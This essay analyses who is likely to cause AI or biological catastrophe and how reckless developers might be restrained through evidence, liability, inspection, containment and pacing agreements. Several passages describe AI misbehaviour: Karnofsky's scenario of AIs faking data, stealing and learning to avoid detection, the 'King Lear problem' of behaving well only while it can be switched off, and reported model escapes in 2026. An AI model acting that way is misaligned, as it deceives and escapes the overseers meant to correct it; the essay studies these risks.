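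*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarizes an account of the path to a biological disaster as a chain of steps. An actor starts with an "irresponsible, misguided, or malicious" intention and forms a biological idea. The actor then turns the idea into data, such as a genome, makes a living organism from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it.

In the model, an actor's chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. An actor must pass every step, so low chances at each step multiply to a negligible chance overall.

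As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose ten powerful actors each pass any given step 90 per cent of the time, while a million weak actors each pass it 10 per cent of the time.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by 10 powerful actors | Expected successes by 1,000,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.01 |

A success almost certainly comes from a weak actor when there are four steps, and probably from a powerful one when there are six. A technology that removed two steps from a six-step chain would barely affect the powerful actors, but it would make success by weak actors a hundred times more common.

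Sandberg and Nelson also conclude that if a biological disaster occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps needed to cause one falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest does the most to limit who succeeds.

Montague later wrote, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, that Sandberg and Nelson considered weak actors together to pose most of the danger. That fits their result for short chains, but they conclude the opposite for long ones.

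Montague thinks that anyone making a new organism capable of a global catastrophe would have to test whether it spreads in the real world, because its spread depends mostly on its surroundings. For example, nobody could have predicted from the genes of the virus that causes COVID-19 that people without symptoms would pass it on. He estimates that this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and doubts that AI would make it easier. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who set out to do harm could make such an organism, which would rule out both accidents and lone terrorists.

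If he is right about the difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson's finding about the hardest step supports his conclusion about weak actors, but his multipliers are not measurements. He also excludes familiar pathogens, arguing that doctors would know how to respond to them. This is reasonable for smallpox, which has a vaccine, but the H1N1 flu of 1977 was an old strain and still spread around the world.

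The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes nearly the opposite view, that most of the risk comes from terrorists, because many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. It attributes the weak record of bioterrorism mainly to technical limits. It estimates that more than 80 per cent of the risk from state weapons programs will come from accidental or unauthorised releases. The post differs from Montague mainly on whether the hardest step will remain difficult.

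For AI, the hardest step at present is training a frontier model, so a chain of steps makes the ten or so developers that can do it the most likely source of catastrophe. Sandberg and Nelson count intention as one of the steps. If one powerful actor in a million has an apocalyptic intention, hardly any attempt will get past that step, however capable the actors are. If one in ten is irresponsible enough, intention is one of the easier steps. A long chain therefore makes the reckless residual the greater concern, because few actors can complete the other steps and rare motives are unlikely to occur among so few.

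Reckless developers also get help with the remaining steps. A terrorist has to hide from the police while buying equipment and finding recruits, but investors and customers pay an AI developer to build the most capable system it can. Until the system turns out to be dangerous, the developer is doing the same work it would do to build a successful product.

An open release of a dangerous model would let everyone else use it without training their own. Weak actors would have to do little more than download and run it, so they could overtake the large developers. There could be enough of them to include members of the apocalyptic residual as well as a great many careless people.

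## What restrains each group

Almost every reckless developer would stop if it knew its AI was about to kill its staff. Members of the apocalyptic residual might carry on, and the news would encourage some of them. This is the most obvious practical difference between the two groups, but evidence of the danger will restrain reckless developers only if they get it in time and believe it. Courts and inspectors also have more power over a company than over someone who is ready to die, though a company has more ways to resist them.

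### Evidence of danger

A warning can stop a developer by raising its estimate of the risk above its threshold. Suppose three developers each have a threshold of 5 per cent, and put the risk from a new model at 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and one in a million. A test then gives a result that is 20 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. If all three reason correctly, their estimates rise to about 17 per cent, 2 per cent and 0.002 per cent, so only the first developer stops.

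Weak evidence therefore stops developers who were already fairly worried but not the most confident ones, who were the most likely to deploy first anyway. Three independent results of the same strength would raise the second developer's estimate to 89 per cent, but the third developer's would still be below 1 per cent.

Real developers also have reasons to explain away a bad result. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines how this might happen in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023). In his story, customer-service AIs give out false information and insult people. Companies train them to stop, and some observers conclude that market pressure is enough to make AI safe. Later, more capable AIs fake research data and steal from bank accounts. The companies train them to stop this too, and the number of known incidents falls.

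An executive takes a chart of this decline as proof that a big enough model will cause no incidents. A colleague replies that the AIs may have learned to avoid only the offences that people detect. The executive rejects every precaution the colleague suggests, from a pause to a larger safety budget, because a less careful competitor would get ahead. By the time evidence from better tools suggests that the AIs want power, AIs already run much of the economy. Some researchers dispute the results, and others publish reassuring ones.

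Karnofsky invented this scenario to illustrate a danger, and he says his argument is far from conclusive. The chart is still a good example of evidence that can't settle the question, because incidents would become rarer whether training had made the AIs honest or better at avoiding detection. A developer that wants to release its model can choose the first explanation without ignoring any of the evidence.

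People who are trying to be impartial can also struggle to reach a conclusion. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

The first unmistakable evidence might also be the catastrophe itself. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more hopeful in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He describes the faults of current models as "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at its task or pursue it too aggressively, but doesn't pretend to do it while working towards an unrelated aim. He thinks developers should see warning signs if that changes, provided they monitor models throughout training and don't wait until a model is good at deception.

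Anthropic's account of the escapes in summer 2026 partly fits his description, since Anthropic attributes them to models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But a developer can dismiss each such fault as a mistake on one task, and may dismiss the first sign of something worse in the same way.

Publishing evidence of danger could also give ideas to people in the apocalyptic residual. This risk is probably small as long as only about ten developers can build a dangerous AI. Suppose a public demonstration doubled the apocalyptic share from one to two people in a million. If the ten developers had 5,000 employees each, the chance that at least one employee was apocalyptic would rise from about 5 to about 10 per cent, and that person would still need access to the right systems. The demonstration would be worth it if it also persuaded two of five reckless developers to stop. If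 100 million people could already run a dangerous model, it would instead add 100 potential attackers.

Evidence that a technology is dangerous may also attract ordinary people, because it is usually evidence that the technology is powerful. As Bostrom recounts, Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the danger of an atomic bomb, and after some delay the US government set out to build one as fast as it could. Many of the scientists said they had joined to keep Nazi Germany from getting the bomb first, but they kept working on it after Germany's defeat.

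### Punishment and liability

Bostrom thinks deterrence makes sense in general but would not be enough for a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. Some members of the apocalyptic residual, such as extortionists, may have some fear of prison because they hope to enjoy the proceeds, but the rest would act despite the threat of prison.

Companies respond to penalties. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulators, and the outcome is still open. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed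 to these results. They also point to steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

Four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media did not follow the same pattern. People can usually tell when a car has caused an injury, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms have done. It would be at least as hard to trace harm to a misaligned AI in time to respond if the AI hid what it was doing.

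Suing after a global catastrophe would be nearly useless. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people. Even at $1 million per life, the damages would be $1,200 trillion, which is 800 times the $1.5 trillion at which investors value Anthropic. There might also be no court left to award them. The owners would lose their company in the catastrophe even without a lawsuit, so liability adds almost nothing to the loss they already face.

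A regulator can get around this by punishing carelessness before anyone is hurt. Suppose a developer that skips an outside safety review has a probability q of having to pay a fine F. If B is what the developer gains from a successful deployment and L is what it loses in a catastrophe, its risk threshold for deploying without the review falls to

(B − qF)/(B + L)

With B = 1 and L = 9, an expected fine of 0.5 halves the threshold from 10 to 5 per cent. That may stop a developer that knowingly accepts the risk. The lower threshold does not affect a developer that has never thought about the risk, but such a developer will pay for the review if it costs less than the expected fine, and may then find out that its model is dangerous. The fine does not deter an employee who wants to end the world.

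The risk of detection can deter even people who don't fear punishment or death, because they still don't want their plans to fail. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American AI for something illicit. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, the officer may as well try. If the company might notice and expose the plan, he could lose the whole operation and probably his life.

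Governments could also threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. A huge data centre is easy to attack and its owner wants to keep it, so the threat would deter a leading developer more than a terrorist with a laptop. Carrying out the threat could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Watching ten companies or eight billion people

A state would have to watch everybody to stop lone attackers from using an easily made weapon. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which each person wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total. He leaves open whether the protection would be worth the danger of abuse.

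Watching the leading AI developers would be far cheaper. If governments stationed 500 inspectors at each of ten companies, at $500,000 per inspector per year, it would cost $2.5 billion a year.

Police can arrest someone for building a bomb, but a company that trains a powerful AI is usually acting within the law. It can afford lawyers and lobbyists, and its government may badly want it to succeed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) notes that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. More generally, Bostrom points out that perfect surveillance inside a state's borders doesn't help if the state itself has strong incentives to do the destructive thing.

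Inspectors also need to know what to look for, and they can't tell a misaligned AI from any other by the chips it runs on. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic offers to report how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. These figures would help outsiders judge how fast the company is developing AI and whether anyone could step in, but they would not reveal what goals a model has.

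Outside evaluators who work inside a company can look more closely, and Anthropic plans to admit several organisations. One rule from METR's assessment in November seems worth copying. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

A company might also rename its work to avoid a restriction. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) tries to define which uses of computing power a slowdown should limit. The safest definition would include everything an AI company does, but that would limit safety research too. Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower one that counts uncertain cases as dangerous, even if some are harmless. Barak thinks it can be hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and that a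 company could disguise training as ordinary use of a model.

Shrinking the large group would make it easier to control. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Keeping a dangerous model's weights on its developer's own servers would have a similar effect. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such limits will need ever harsher enforcement as training gets cheaper. They also fear that if everyone relies on a few models, one flaw will affect everyone, and that only researchers at the companies developing those models will have the access they need to study safety.

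The objection to restricting access is strongest where the few remaining developers are themselves reckless. Restricting access keeps a dangerous model away from both apocalyptic and careless users, but it does not restrain the company that made it.

Screening is better suited to finding employees in the apocalyptic residual than people in the reckless residual. Bostrom recommends it for certain biological laboratories and thinks it could give governments a few years to prepare other defences. Screening the head of an AI company for overconfidence seems harder, and investors may mistake that overconfidence for vision.

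### Changing people's minds

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would do much against Type-1 dangers such as "easy nukes". In some of these cases, one willing person anywhere in the world could cause the devastation, so persuading thousands of others would not prevent it. Even where devastation would take hundreds of attackers, he expects that halving the apocalyptic residual would help little.

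He is more hopeful when only a few states or other powerful actors have the means. A technology that let either of two rivals strike first without fear of retaliation would be much less alarming if they were as friendly as Finland and Sweden. There are also few enough leading AI developers that trying to persuade them is worthwhile.

A little more caution may change very few decisions, though. A developer that lowers its threshold from 10 to 5 per cent acts differently only if it puts the risk between the two. If its estimates could fall anywhere from one in a million to certainty, with every order of magnitude equally likely, that would happen about one time in 20. Bostrom makes a similar point about actions that are ruinous only if many people take them. If people will take such an action when it saves them at least 1 per cent of their income, doubling their altruism prevents disaster only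 when the saving is between 1 and 2 per cent.

One actor's caution may also achieve little if, as Bostrom warns, less careful actors soon get the same technology. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 50 per cent chance of deploying a dangerous AI. The chance that at least one does is 99.9 per cent, and making one developer perfectly safe lowers it only to 99.8 per cent. If the cautious developer is well ahead of the others, its caution could help more by delaying deployment, as long as somebody uses the delay to prepare.

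In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković thinks it is worth trying to shrink the apocalyptic residual anyway. He argues that its membership can change, and that we should ask which experiences put someone in it. His main answer is totalitarianism, by which he means both repressive governments and the ideologies behind them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth.

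Ćirković wants governments to resist totalitarianism and to deradicalise the people it has damaged. He accepts that this might not reduce the residual to zero, but says it would buy time. He also thinks that even a Type-1 catastrophe probably requires some minimum number of people working together, so a smaller residual might have too few people to cause one. And he worries that mass surveillance of the kind Bostrom describes could become totalitarian and so create more people like Ye.

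The warning that surveillance could motivate more attacks is a good one. If surveillance catches half of all attackers but doubles the number of people who want to attack, as many will get through as before. The evidence that totalitarianism accounts for much of the residual is weaker, since it comes largely from a novel, *The Three-Body Problem*. Even in the novel, Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire with ecological motives. Aum Shinrikyo, RISE and the man who bombed the Palm Springs clinic all came from democracies. Aum's ideology might count as totalitarian under such a broad definition, but so would the ideology of almost any violent cult.

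Deradicalisation would also not restrain a developer with ordinary motives. Such a developer needs a better estimate of the risk, or a reason to care about other people's losses.

### Containing a reckless developer

A reckless deployment need not end in catastrophe if other people can contain it. Karnofsky hopes cautious developers will collectively be strong enough to do so. They could use safe AI systems to find and fix security holes, speed up safety research and look for dangerous projects elsewhere. A misaligned AI would then have to compete with equally capable safe systems for money and allies. For this to work, cautious developers would have to keep up with careless ones without deploying something dangerous themselves.

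Barak argues that well-meaning actors should be able to anticipate many attacks if more computing power means more intelligence, and if they have most of that power and use it wisely. He is fairly confident that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because it makes repairs cheap and can monitor a small hospital's network around the clock. He is less sure about biological weapons.

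Careful developers could plausibly have enough computing power to defend against a reckless one's system if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all careful. Epoch AI estimates that these three had about three quarters of the combined computing power of the five largest American developers at the end of 2025. But if the reckless share is near the top of the 20 to 80 per cent range, careful developers may be the weaker side. Every developer is also tempted to believe that it is one of the careful ones and to race ahead to protect everyone. The supposedly safe systems may not defend anybody if they share a flaw with the dangerous one because their developers used similar methods.

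Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect to need such a contest. They regard AI as a tool that will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. They expect organisations to give an AI important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them as quickly as possible, they think it will be switched off long before it controls a factory. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine the inside of a system they suspect of it.

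"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It argues that the main protection lies outside the AI, in secure computer networks, financial controls and people who check important decisions. These would also help against malicious users.

Karnofsky's "King Lear problem" is a direct reply to the argument from gradual trust. Lear's two elder daughters acted lovingly while he was deciding how to divide his kingdom, and showed their contempt once he had given it away. An AI may likewise behave well for as long as people can switch it off, and success at small jobs would not show how it would behave once they no longer could.

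The slow spread of AI through hospitals and airlines also offers little protection if the dangerous use is inside the company that made it. Anthropic says AI has begun to automate more of the work of building AI. A developer can use AI this way without waiting for hospitals or airlines to adopt it. Barak adds that failures in such closed settings are more likely to go unnoticed than failures in front of millions of users.

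Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their case leaves out military AI, and that a careless company could be powerful enough to bring down civilization before it went out of business. They think the answer is to prevent any company from becoming that powerful. A speculative risk isn't necessarily small. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observation settled the question, but developers can't yet observe an AI's aims as reliably.

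Outside protections are still worth having because they work whatever the motive for deployment. In the earlier example of 20 developers, there was a 25 per cent chance that nobody would stop a dangerous system. Even if no developer became more careful, better defences that cut this figure to 5 per cent would reduce the overall risk from 9.5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

### Agreements between rivals

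In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies pace themselves using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which companies would each adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their AI.

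On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and for requiring adequate safeguards before each step. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, the education researcher Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

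Even a movable limit could hold back a developer that is sure its own model is safe, depending on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If each company decides for itself, the most confident one will pass every limit first, as it would have without the limits.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. He thinks a perplexity limit would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much better at planning and acting, the abilities that make misalignment dangerous.

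A workable agreement could still restrain developers that deploy only because they expect a worse rival to do so. In the earlier example, a developer that counted everyone's losses had a threshold of about 20 per cent because its rival's system had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If an agreement reduced that chance to 1 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 1.1 per cent. The developer would become more careful even if its values and its estimate of its own model's risk stayed the same.

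Competition law may make it harder for AI companies to slow down together, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

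Separate promises, like those in Pachocki's proposal, may be easier to defend in court than a joint agreement, but they are also easier to abandon. Anthropic abandoned its promise to stop unilaterally in February. Even a binding agreement among the American companies would leave out the five Chinese developers among the leading ten, so each American company could still argue that someone worse would go first.
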